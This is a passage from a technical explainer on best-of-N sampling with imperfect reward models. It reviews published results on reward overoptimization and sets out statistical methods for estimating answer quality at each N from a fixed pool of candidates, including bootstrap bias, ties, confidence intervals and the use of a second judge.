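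*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the AlpacaFarm results as showing that, with this noise, quality fell once N exceeded 16. The default N in AlpacaFarm was 1,024.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with openly available models, both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped. They also tested groups of five judges trained on the same data from different random starting points. Overoptimization did not appear at any N up to 12,500 when an answer's score was the lowest of the five, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement, but it did appear when the score was a plain average and the labels were noisy.

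They report that, at N = 12,500, groups of judges improved true quality over single judges by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. A single judge may be well past its peak at that N, so the advantage would be smaller against a single judge at its own best N.

### One pool of answers and 32 judges

Khalaf and colleagues used the answer collection from that experiment to test their theory of the four regimes. The collection contains 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, all generated by a 1.4-billion-parameter model and scored by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained 44-million-parameter judges on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 preference pairs, with either clean labels or 25% noise, using four random seeds for each combination. Each of the 32 judges scored every answer to 800 of the prompts, about 10 million answers.

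The quality curves took several shapes:

- **Rise, then fall.** This happened even with clean labels, and the examples that Khalaf and colleagues point to are judges trained on 10,000 and 20,000 pairs. It was more pronounced with noise and with less training data.
- **Immediate fall.** For some judges, every increase in N made the answers worse, so the best N was 1.
- **Late rise.** Some judges trained on 20,000 or 80,000 noisy pairs gave flat or falling quality at small and medium N, followed by a sudden improvement at large N.

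The late rises are the best evidence so far that a search for the best N shouldn't stop at the first drop. Khalaf and colleagues did not investigate what caused the rises.

The immediate falls are harder to explain. Going from N = 1 to N = 2 changes average quality by half the average difference in quality between the answer the judge prefers and the one it rejects. If quality falls at N = 2, the judge's preferred answer in a random pair must be worse on average than the other one. Yet these judges were trained on pairs of exactly this kind, and similar judges trained by Coste and colleagues picked the better answer in 60–75% of pairs. A judge with 60% accuracy could still lower quality if its mistakes were on the pairs with the largest quality differences, but a failed training run seems just as plausible.

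Khalaf and colleagues suggest, as one potential explanation, that a judge's errors may show up early when the training set is large, so that quality declines from the start. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that more data improved judges of every size.

They also built a judge with a known fault. For 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, its proxy score equaled the true score except in a slice at the top of the ranking, where they reversed the order. Even when the slice was only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen setting beat ordinary best-of-N by 10% from about N = 50 onward. At N = 50, the winner comes from that top 5% in 92% of cases.

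### Math accuracy and a penalty for atypical answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports more recent experiments with an answer key. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, wrote up to 512 answers per question, and one of three public reward models selected an answer. On GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased with all three reward models. The best of them, from the OpenAssistant project, peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512.

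Yu and colleagues tried to prevent the fall by lowering the scores of unusual answers. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of internal numbers before scoring it. They trained a small network to predict those numbers for typical answers to GSM8K training questions. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike its training examples, so they subtracted a constant multiple of its prediction error from the reward model's score. Training the network requires only prompts and the generating model's own answers, with no labels.

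The table shows percent accuracy at the best N and at N = 512. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers varied reasoning tasks.

| Task | Judge alone | Penalty alone | Judge minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

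On GSM8K the penalty removed most of the decline. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy with the penalty improved steadily with N, but their figures include a drop of 1.5 points after the peak. They also report a 15.5% improvement over the judge alone at N = 512. This is a relative improvement, and it matches a comparison of the peak accuracy with the penalty to the accuracy of the judge alone at N = 512. With both at N = 512, the difference is 9.6 percentage points.

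On all three tasks, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the judge's score did better than choosing by the judge's score at its best N. The judge is therefore a poor one for these tasks, and the result reflects that as much as it reflects the effect of the penalty.

Formatting probably explains part of the result. In one of the paper's examples, the judge's top choice among 1,000 solutions is long, wrong and missing the required marker before the final answer, while the penalty favors a short, correct solution in the right format. Many BIG-Bench Hard questions are multiple choice, where guessing would score far above 1.7%, so at N = 512 the judge was probably picking mostly answers that the grading program couldn't match to the key. The drop in quality may be much smaller for a user who reads the answers.

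### Robots with a faulty simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also applies best-of-N selection to robot actions. A model called π0.5 takes a scene and an instruction, such as putting an apple on a plate, and generates N short sequences of movements. The judge runs each one in a physics simulator, scores it for safety and progress, and picks the highest-scoring one. The robot, which is also simulated, carries out five control steps before the process repeats, so one attempt at a task can involve 40 selections.

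The true score comes from the same scoring rule in an accurate copy of the simulator. Khattar and colleagues damaged the judge's copy either by adding random errors of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects, by making the simulated arm respond too weakly to commands, or by making it respond too strongly. They tested 60 task cases ten times each with N up to 75.

| Judge | Completed safely, N = 1 | Completed safely, N = 75 | Safety violations, N = 1 | Safety violations, N = 75 |
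|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate simulator | 43.8% | 49.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% |
| Position errors | 43.8% | 44.5% | 10.3% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak | 43.8% | 48.7% | 10.3% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 43.8% | 47.8% | 10.3% | 9.5% |

On average, selection with a faulty judge still helped slightly, and its main drawback was losing most of the safety improvement. Even with the accurate judge, there was little reason to use a large N if the goal was to finish tasks safely, because the rate of safe completion reached about 50% by N = 5.

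Some groups of tasks got worse as N grew. On the hardest tasks near human hands, with an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. In a soda-can task, position errors reduced safe completions from five in ten attempts at N = 5 to one in ten at N = 75. Khattar and colleagues say they chose these examples after seeing the results. When they repeated the test near human hands with 18 attempts per case, safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%, but a similar pattern in an obstacle-avoidance group became weaker. In both groups the proxy score also fell between N = 30 and N = 75, so these drops are not overoptimization in the strict sense.

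Their analysis of individual decisions is more convincing. For the position errors, they took saved sets of 75 candidate actions and let the judge choose from the first 5, then from more, up to all 75. It could choose only actions that it predicted to be safe. The number of choices that were actually unsafe rose from 95 to 161. Since the situations and candidates were the same throughout, the larger N must have caused the increase. Rejecting every action with a predicted violation can't prevent this increase, because the judge predicts no violation for the unsafe actions it chooses.

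Softer selection at N = 75 raised safe completion to 53.0% for the weak arm and 52.2% for the strong one. The best setting depended on the type of error, so this method also needed tuning.

### How far apart the peaks are

| Source | Judge | Task | Noise or injected error | Largest N | Peak of true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | 6B math judge | GSM8K | None added | Above 400 | About 400 |
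| Gao and colleagues | 3M–3B reward models | General instructions | None | 60,000 | Depends on judge size and data |
| Dubois and colleagues | Reward model trained on simulated preferences | General instructions | 25% of labels flipped | 1,024 by default | About 16 |
| Coste and colleagues | Five 44M judges, lowest score counts | General instructions | None or 25% | 12,500 | No fall found |
| Coste and colleagues | Five 44M judges, plain average | General instructions | 25% | 12,500 | Below 12,500 |
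| Khalaf and colleagues | Single 44M judges | General instructions | None or 25% | 12,600 | N = 1 for some, later for others |
| Yu and colleagues | Three public reward models | GSM8K | None added | 512 | Between 2 and 256 |
| Khattar and colleagues | Simulator, arm too strong | Robot tasks near human hands | Wrong dynamics | 75 | Below 75 |

The best N ranges from 1 to somewhere in the thousands or beyond. Even the two peaks with a definite location, N = 16 and N = 400, differ by a factor of 25. In Gao and colleagues' formula, these peaks are at d = 1.35 and d = 2.23. If both curves followed the formula, a 65% difference in α/β would explain the gap.

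These results reveal very little about the best N for a new judge. The rows differ in task, judge, noise and definition of the true score simultaneously, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any single factor. Comparisons within experiments are more informative. They suggest that a judge with little training data or noisy labels needs more caution at large N, and that a larger judge trained in the same way will usually select better answers. Neither finding provides a specific N for a downloaded reward model.

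Gao and colleagues' formula could fill the gap, since it has only two unknown constants, which can be solved for with two measurements of true quality. Suppose true quality is 0.50 standard deviations above its starting level at N = 4 and 0.60 above at N = 16. The formula then puts the peak at N = 16. If the second measurement were 0.70, the peak would be at about N = 140. Measurements from 100 prompts would have an error of roughly 0.1, so a user would need far more prompts, or measurements closer to the peak. The formula also allows at most one turning point, like the theorem that fails without an extra condition, so it can't describe every possible curve.

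### Problems with the stand-ins for truth

A gold model is also a reward model, and it makes mistakes. At very large N the winners are unusual answers, and the gold model's scores for them may be no more reliable than the judge's. If both models overrate long answers, for example, the gold score can keep rising after human readers would have noticed a decline, and the measured peak will be at too large an N. Answer keys largely avoid this problem, but they work only for tasks with a definite answer, and a well-reasoned answer can be marked wrong because of its formatting.

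The judges in these experiments are also unusually close to the true score they predict. Gao and colleagues' judges shared the gold model's GPT-3 architecture and learned from its perfectly consistent labels on answers from the same kind of model they would later judge. Khalaf and colleagues drew their training pairs from the same collection the judges later ranked. A commercial reward model usually learns from people who disagree, and it often scores answers from a model whose answers were not in its training data. These differences probably move the peak to a smaller N. But many current reward models have far more than 44 million parameters, which should make them more robust.

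Finally, computing time limits how large an N experiments can test. Coste and colleagues stopped at 12,500 answers per prompt because generating and scoring that many for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-center graphics processor. If a curve is still rising at the largest N tested, as some of theirs may have been, the experiment gives only a lower bound on the best N. This matters less to someone who can generate at most 64 answers per prompt, because they only need to know whether quality falls before 64.

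## Estimating quality at every N from one fixed pool of candidates

A single pool of M answers per prompt is enough to estimate the quality of best-of-N for every N from 1 to M. The model writes the answers, the selection judge scores each one once, and a held-out scorer (a second judge, a person or a test) grades them too. The estimates use only these two sets of scores. With M = 64, this method takes 64 answers per prompt, while testing N = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 with fresh answers takes 127 and gives only one trial at each N.

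### Averaging over every subset

The answers in a pool are independent draws from the same model, so any 4 of the 64 test best-of-4 as fairly as 4 new answers would. A short formula gives the winner's average held-out score over all 635,376 ways to choose 4 answers from 64.

Rank the candidates by proxy score, from 1 for the worst to M for the best. Candidate i wins a subset of size N if it is in the subset and the other N − 1 members all come from the i − 1 candidates ranked below it. This is true of C(i − 1, N − 1) subsets out of C(M, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The candidate's weight is therefore

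C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N),

and the estimate is the sum of the held-out scores multiplied by these weights. OpenAI's post on the mathematics of best-of-N describes this estimator and refers readers to an appendix of *WebGPT* (2021) for the formal derivation.

Here is an invented pool of five, with the weights at each N:

| Proxy rank | Held-out score | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
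| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Estimated quality | | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The judge's favorite is the worst answer in the pool. At N = 2 it wins 40% of the subsets, and the good answer the judge ranks second wins often enough to make the estimated quality slightly higher than that of a random pick. At N = 5 the favorite always wins. One prompt with five answers is far too little evidence for choosing N, but averaging such estimates over many prompts gives an estimate of the whole quality curve.

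The subset counts for a large pool are too big for ordinary computer arithmetic, so it is easier to compute the weights one at a time from the top candidate down. The top candidate has weight N/M, and multiplying the weight at rank i + 1 by (i − N + 1)/i gives the weight at rank i.

The method assumes that an answer's proxy score doesn't depend on the other answers in the pool. This holds for a judge that grades answers one at a time, but it may not hold for one that compares answers with each other, because an answer's place in a tournament of 64 can differ from its place in a tournament of 4. With a comparative judge, one has to rerun the tournament on actual subsets. The method also fails if the model conditions on its earlier answers to produce a different one each time, because the first 4 answers would then be unlike the last 4.

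### The same formula in pass@k

Programmers who test code-writing models use a closely related number, pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs is correct. If c of the M programs in a pool pass their tests, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(M − c, k) / C(M, k).

The fraction is the share of subsets that contain only failures. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated pools. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, prove the same for graded rewards instead of pass or fail, using the weights in the table above.

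In their version, however, the formula ranks the answers by the same reward that it averages. That is best-of-N with a perfect judge, so the curve can never fall. With a real judge, the formula ranks the answers by proxy score and averages their held-out scores. The estimate is still unbiased, but the curve can take any of the shapes in the theory section.

Suppose two of five answers are correct and the judge ranks them third and fourth. Then pass@2 is 0.7, but best-of-2 with this judge has a success rate of only 0.3. With all five answers, pass@5 is 1, but best-of-5 fails because the judge ranks an incorrect answer first. A pass@k curve therefore gives an upper limit on the success rate of selection, and using it to set N assumes that the judge makes no mistakes.

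### Drawing subsets at random

A program can also estimate the curve by simulation. It repeatedly draws N different candidates from the pool, records the held-out score of the one the judge prefers, and averages the results. This estimates the same value as the formula but adds simulation noise. In the pool of five, the winner's score at N = 3 has a standard deviation of 0.32 across subsets, so the average has a standard error of about 0.03 with 100 random subsets and 0.003 with 10,000. The pool has only ten subsets of three, so a program can get the exact answer by averaging over all of them or using the formula.

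The bootstrap, a common statistical method, draws with replacement, so the same candidate can appear several times in one sample. Candidate i then wins if all N draws have rank i or lower and at least one of them is candidate i itself. Its weight is

(i/M)^N − ((i − 1)/M)^N.

This looks like a small change, but in the pool of five it makes most of the decline disappear:

| Estimate | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 5 |
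|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subsets | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Bootstrap | 0.500 | 0.516 | 0.486 | 0.445 | 0.405 |

From N = 2 to N = 5, the exact estimate falls by 0.32 but the bootstrap estimate falls by only 0.11, because five draws with replacement include all five candidates just 3.8% of the time. In 86% of samples, they include three or four different candidates. The candidate the judge scores highest is missing from 33% of samples, and in those samples a better answer is selected.

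Repeats don't affect which candidate wins, so a bootstrap sample with d different candidates is equivalent to a random subset of size d. The bootstrap estimate at N is therefore a weighted average of the exact estimates at N and at smaller values. In a pool of 64, a bootstrap sample of 64 contains about 41 different candidates on average, so the estimate for best-of-64 is closer to best-of-41. This makes the estimate too low where quality rises with N and too high where it falls. For pass@k, which can only rise with k, the with-replacement estimate is too low on average.

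### A dispute about bias

Some researchers don't accept that the unbiased estimate is better. The disagreement comes from research on tuning machine-learning models, where people train a model with many settings, keep the best, and want to know how good the best of n runs would typically be. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed the with-replacement weights for this purpose. They calculated the weights exactly, which avoids the simulation noise of an ordinary bootstrap but keeps its bias.

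*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that these weights underestimate the expected maximum and recommended the all-subsets weights instead. In one of its simulations with 25 training runs per model, the biased estimate ranked the worse of two text classifiers above the better one once n reached 20.

All five researchers behind the 2019 paper replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021). They simulated pools of 30 scores and found that the unbiased estimate varied most from pool to pool, while the with-replacement estimate had the smallest average squared error. They also compared two real classifiers using 15 to 30 training runs each, with n equal to the number of runs, and the unbiased estimate picked the worse classifier more often. They recommend the with-replacement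 estimate, despite its bias.

Both sides are right about a single pool, which is the case they studied. Choosing N for best-of-N usually involves hundreds of pools, one per prompt, and averaging over prompts reduces the noise but not the bias. Let σ be the standard deviation of the held-out scores among the judge's top candidates, and suppose it is about the same at every rank. At N = M in a large pool, the bootstrap estimate has 46% of the variance of the exact estimate. This reduction in variance outweighs a bias of up to 0.73σ with one prompt, but only up to 0.07σ with 100 prompts.

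People who compare training runs can tolerate an estimate that is somewhat low for every model. But someone choosing N needs to detect a fall in quality, and the bootstrap flattens a falling quality curve. The all-subsets estimate is therefore the better default for choosing N.

### How large the pool should be

The all-subsets estimate is unbiased even at N = M, but in that case it uses only one answer per prompt, the judge's top choice. At M = 2N, the top-ranked candidates get weights of about 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. At M = 10N, the weights are about 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08, so many more answers contribute to the estimate.

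If the scatter σ is the same at every rank and N is at least 10 or so, the noise in the estimate for one prompt equals that of a plain average of about 2M/N − 1 answers. The same assumptions give the noise in the estimated change from N/2 to N, which matters more for choosing N:

| M/N | Answers in an equally noisy plain average | Noise in the change from N/2 to N, one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.58σ |
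| 2 | 3 | 0.28σ |
| 4 | 7 | 0.17σ |
| 10 | 19 | 0.10σ |

Averaging over P prompts divides the last column by √P. Doubling the pool from M = N to M = 2N reduces the variance of the change by a factor of 4.4, while doubling the number of prompts, which takes the same effort, reduces it by a factor of 2.

Some prompts truly gain more than others from a larger N, though, and averaging out that variation requires more prompts rather than a larger pool. If the true gain varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1σ, it is better to double the pool until M = 4N and to add prompts after that.

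A pool about four times the largest N being seriously considered therefore seems defensible for an average over a few hundred prompts. This rule of thumb depends on the assumptions above, and a team with thousands of prompts can use a smaller pool. For the curve of a single prompt, the pool should be larger. Lindsay and Liu (2009), in *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*, studied a similar problem, estimating from one data set how often a statistical test would reject a model at smaller sample sizes. They warn of "considerable uncertainty" when the full data set is at most ten times the size of the subsample.

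Published experiments often test values of N up to the full size of the pool. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) generated 256 solutions to each of 128 math problems and tested N at powers of two up to 256. At N = 256, there is only one trial per problem. A success rate of 50% would have a standard error of 4.4 points, which is large compared with most differences between neighboring values of N.

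The curve will look smooth because neighboring values of N use almost the same answers with almost the same weights. This smoothness is not evidence that many separate measurements agree, and a rise or fall near N = M may come from a handful of unusual top-ranked answers.

A pool of M candidates can't give an unbiased estimate when N is greater than M. Walder and Karkhanis prove this for pass@k. The expected value of any function of M pass-or-fail results is a polynomial in the success rate of degree at most M, while the probability that k attempts all fail is a polynomial of degree k, so the two can't match at every success rate when k is greater than M.

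One can still extrapolate by assuming a model of how success rates vary across tasks. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) use a mixture of beta distributions, a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1. They fitted this model to ten attempts per task and predicted the average of pass@1 through pass@60. The average error was 2.9 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for plugging in the observed success rates. They recommend the direct formula whenever the pool is large enough.

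This kind of extrapolation is much riskier for best-of-N with an imperfect judge. Beyond the pool size, a pass@k curve depends only on how often the model succeeds, but a quality curve also depends on how good the answers are that the judge would rate above everything in the pool, and the pool contains none of those.

### When the judge gives equal scores

Judges that grade on a short scale often give several candidates the same score, but the formula requires a distinct rank for each. If the deployed system breaks ties at random, replacing each tied candidate's held-out score with the average held-out score of its tied group gives the exact estimate. The same method works if the system keeps the tied answer that the model wrote first, because the order of independent draws is unrelated to their quality. If the system keeps the shortest tied answer, the ranking should also place shorter answers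 higher within each tied group.

Suppose the judge gave the top two candidates in the pool of five the same grade. Their held-out scores are 0.9 and 0.2, so each counts as 0.55:

| Treatment of the tie | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the group | 0.50 | 0.555 | 0.555 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Better answer ranked higher | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Worse answer ranked higher | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

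The case in the second row can easily arise by accident. In Python, for example, sorting pairs of proxy and held-out scores orders candidates with tied proxy scores by their held-out scores. Selection then uses information the judge doesn't have, so the estimate is too high at every N above 1. With a coarse judge and a large pool, this error could be bigger than the effect under study.

Ties also limit the effect of increasing N. Once nearly every subset contains an answer with the top grade, the winner is a random choice among the answers with that grade, and the quality curve flattens.

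### Confidence intervals and differences

A study with 200 prompts and 64 answers per prompt has 12,800 answers, but they aren't independent, because answers tend to be better on easy prompts than on hard ones. The user wants to know how the system will do on new prompts, so the prompt is the right unit for measuring uncertainty.

The program calculates the all-subsets curve once for each prompt. It then draws 200 prompts with replacement from the original 200, keeping each prompt's whole curve together, and averages the curves. It repeats the drawing and averaging a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the averages at each N gives a 95% confidence interval. If several prompts come from the same document or conversation, the program should draw whole documents or conversations instead of individual prompts.

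Resampling prompts with replacement is acceptable because an average over prompts changes only slightly when one is missing. Resampling candidates this way caused trouble earlier because losing a single candidate can change the winner of a pool. When Tang and colleagues resampled within pools of 50 to build nominal 95% intervals for the expected maximum, the intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by N = 20.

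Small sets of prompts give wide intervals no matter how they are calculated. Tironi and colleagues used 30 competition math problems with five attempts at each, and the intervals for their repeated-success measures were 25 to 30 points wide.

Choosing N depends on differences in quality between values of N, which are easier to measure than the level of quality at each N. Suppose the prompt-level estimates at N = 4 and N = 16 both have a standard deviation of 20 points across 200 prompts, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. Each average then has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the two estimates came from separate sets of prompts, their difference would have a standard error of 2.0 points. Taking the difference within each prompt cancels most of the variation in difficulty and reduces the standard error to 0.63 points.

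A gain of 1.5 points would be less than one standard error by the first calculation and more than two by the second. Overlapping confidence intervals on a plot of the quality curve therefore don't show that two values of N perform equally well. Comparing them requires a confidence interval for the difference, calculated using the same resampled prompts for both values.

### Reporting quality after choosing N

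The estimate for the N that looks best tends to be too high, as the first section explained. If two values of N have the same true quality, the higher estimate is too high by an average of 0.4 standard errors of the paired difference. In the example above, that is 0.25 points, compared with 0.8 if each N were estimated on its own set of prompts. Comparing more values of N increases the overstatement.

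*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) shows that, for most problems of interest, no method gives an unbiased estimate of the best option's value in every case. But one can choose whether the estimate tends to be too high or too low, and a low estimate is safer when claiming that a system beats a baseline.

Gui and colleagues choose N on one half of the labeled data and estimate quality at that N on the other half. This estimate is unbiased for the chosen N. On average, it is no higher than the quality at the true best N, because the chosen N may not be the best one.

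The prompts used to choose N must be different from the prompts used to report results. If a team chooses N on the first 32 answers to each prompt and reports on the other 32, the two halves have independent sampling noise but share the same prompts. An N that happens to suit those prompts unusually well will look good in both halves.

With few prompts, a team can choose N on each half of the prompts, test it on the other half and average the two results, so that every prompt contributes to the reported figure. The two halves may give different values of N. The average then describes how well the procedure for choosing N works with half the data, rather than estimating quality at any single N.

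### Majority-of-the-Bests

The same kind of resampling can also choose an answer. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that best-of-N is partly a matter of luck. Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, answered one multiple-choice math question correctly in 30% of 1,400 samples. Selecting answers with a reward model called ArmoRM raised the success rate, but it stayed below 80% even at large N. Of 500 such questions, about 175 had a success rate between 10% and 90% at N = 64.

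On many of these questions, the correct answer is still the most likely result of best-of-N, so running best-of-N many times and taking the most common result would get them right almost every time. Generating new answers for each run takes a lot of compute, so Rakhsha and colleagues resample the pool they already have. Their method draws m of the N answers with replacement, records the final answer given by the highest-scoring one, repeats this about 10,000 times, and returns the final answer recorded most often.

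If m equaled N, the top-scoring answer would appear in at least 63% of the samples and win each sample it appeared in, so the result would always match ordinary best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the resampled results approach the true distribution of best-of-m if m grows with N while m/N approaches zero. Their simple rule is m = √N, rounded down. For N = 128, m is 11, and the top-scoring answer wins about 8% of the samples instead of 63%.

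They also offer an adaptive rule that tries m = N, 0.75N, 0.75²N and so on, and picks the size at which the distribution of winning answers changes least from one step to the next. In their tests, both rules were nearly as accurate as the best m.

With N = 128, the method beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, language model and reward model. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH-500, using the adaptive rule. Majority voting returns the most common final answer without using the judge. Weighted best-of-N adds up the proxy scores of the candidates that share each final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

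| Model and judge | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted best-of-N | Majority-of-the-Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ArmoRM | 51.6 | 60.7 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ArmoRM | 52.2 | 52.9 | 53.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ArmoRM | 60.6 | 66.4 | 67.1 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRM | 56.7 | 60.7 | 63.6 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 55.0 | 52.9 | 56.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GRM | 64.0 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 70.0 |

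The gains are 2.5 to about 11 points over best-of-N, but at most 2.5 over weighted best-of-N. Much of the improvement seems to come from favoring answers that several candidates share, which weighted best-of-N also does. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Qwen2.5 with the GRM judge scored 77.4% with Majority-of-the-Bests and 77.7% with best-of-N, a difference well within the noise.

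Majority-of-the-Bests needs final answers that can match exactly, so it can't choose among essays. When the most likely result of best-of-m is wrong, the method returns it nearly every time, whereas ordinary best-of-m would sometimes return a correct answer. Because m is much smaller than N, the method also loses some of the benefit of a large N. Rakhsha and colleagues found that this loss is largest on questions where the model is rarely right but the judge is accurate.

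This calculation can't determine which N to use. It uses only the proxy scores and the answers themselves, so it can show how stable the judge's choice is, but not whether that choice is right.

### Errors that resampling can't remove

All quality estimates in this section treat the held-out score as the true score. If the held-out scorer overrates every answer by the same amount, the curve shifts up but the best N doesn't change. If the scorer's errors depend on the judge's ranking, the estimate of the best N can be wrong.

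Suppose the judge ranks a confident, well-written but false answer highest in the pool of five. The answer's true score is 0.2, but the held-out scorer, a second language model, also overrates this style and gives it 0.95. It scores the other four answers correctly.

| Scores used | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Second model's | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

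One shared error has turned a curve that peaks at N = 2 into one that rises throughout, even though the arithmetic in the second row is exact and the weights are unbiased. If the second model makes this mistake on most prompts, a larger pool and more prompts will only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong curve.

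## Scoring the winners with a second judge

A second judge is usually the easiest held-out scorer to get. The selection judge, A, picks a winner at each N. The second judge, B, scores those winners, and the user chooses the N where B's average score is highest. B can be another reward model or a language model with a grading prompt. It needs no human labels, and the all-subsets estimator uses A's ranking and B's scores to estimate the winners' average B score at every N.

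In the pool of five at the end of the last section, a single error that B shared with A turned a falling curve into a rising one. Whether we can trust B's curve therefore depends on how B's errors relate to A's ranking.

### B can be inaccurate and still find the best N

Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and f(N) is the share of winners that are right. B accepts right answers with probability t and wrong answers with probability w, and these rates are the same wherever A ranked the answer. B's curve is then

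w + (t − w)·f(N).

This is the true curve, shifted and compressed vertically, and it peaks at the same N as long as t is greater than w. With t = 0.8 and w = 0.3, a true rise from 60% to 70% appears as a rise from 60% to 65%. Because the visible change is half as large, the user needs about four times as many prompts to detect it.

So B doesn't have to be very accurate, but t and w must stay the same as N grows and the winners come from higher in A's ranking. If w is larger for the wrong answers that A scores highest, this adds an upward bias to B's curve at large N.

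### How shared error moves the apparent peak

The invented judge from the theory section, r(u) = u − 0.5u^50, shows how large this effect can be. The calculation is also an illustration, not a published result.

If A's score for an answer is its percentile u, A overrates answers at that percentile by 0.5u^50 on average. Suppose B shares a fraction s of this overrating and makes no other errors that depend on A's ranking. B's average score at percentile u is then

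u − 0.5(1 − s)u^50.

The same formula covers a B that makes A's full error on a fraction s of the overrated answers and scores the rest correctly, because only the average matters. The rule for powers gives B's curve:

N/(N + 1) − 0.5(1 − s)·N/(N + 50).

The benefit of a better-ranked winner grows at the rate 1/(N + 1)², as before. The damage that B can detect grows at the rate 25(1 − s)/(N + 50)². Setting the two equal and writing k for 5√(1 − s) puts the peak of B's curve at

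N = (50 − k)/(k − 1).

| Share of A's flaw that B shares | Best N according to B | B's average score there | True score there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| 50% | 18 | 0.881 | 0.815 |
| 80% | 39 | 0.931 | 0.756 |
| 90% | 83 | 0.957 | 0.676 |
| 96% or more | No peak | Rises towards 0.98 or higher | Falls towards 0.5 |

If B shares half of the flaw, little is lost, because the true curve is fairly flat around its peak. Beyond half, the loss grows quickly. At 96%, k equals 1 and the formula has no finite solution, which means the damage visible to B stays smaller than the benefit however large N gets. Once B shares about 88% of the flaw, a user limited to 64 answers per prompt would see B's curve rise all the way to 64.

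B's score at its own recommended N also goes up as the recommendation gets worse, so a high score from B is no reassurance.

### A fall is better evidence than a rise

B's average score for the winners is their average true score plus B's average error on them. If B shares A's errors, B's average error tends to grow with N, because a larger N brings in more of the answers that A overrates. If B's curve falls despite this, true quality must have fallen by at least as much. If B's curve rises, we can't tell from the curve whether the winners are better or more overrated.

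A fall in B's scores doesn't prove that quality is falling, since B can be biased. If A correctly prefers thorough answers and B marks down anything long, B's scores can fall while quality improves. It helps to read some of the winners that B marked down, or to check whether a different kind of scorer shows the same fall. In Pombal and colleagues' translation experiment, the fall in COMET's score is more convincing because a simple measure of word overlap also fell.

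The asymmetry suggests treating the N where B's curve starts to fall as a rough upper limit on the best N. If the curve does not fall, it provides no upper limit.

### A coding experiment with hidden tests

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how far a language-model judge's scores drift from the true scores as selection gets stronger, using 120 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, wrote 16 programs for each problem, then judged them without running them or seeing a reference solution. Hidden unit tests supplied the true scores.

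When the number of programs sampled per problem increased from 1 to 16, the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and this pass rate grew from 20 percentage points to 58.8 (95% confidence interval 50.6 to 66.9), so the acceptance rate nearly doubled, from about 47% to about 88%.

The flat pass rate doesn't measure how bad the judge is, though, because selection can help only on problems where the 16 programs include both passes and failures. If a small model fails some problems every time and solves others every time, even a perfect judge can barely raise the pass rate.

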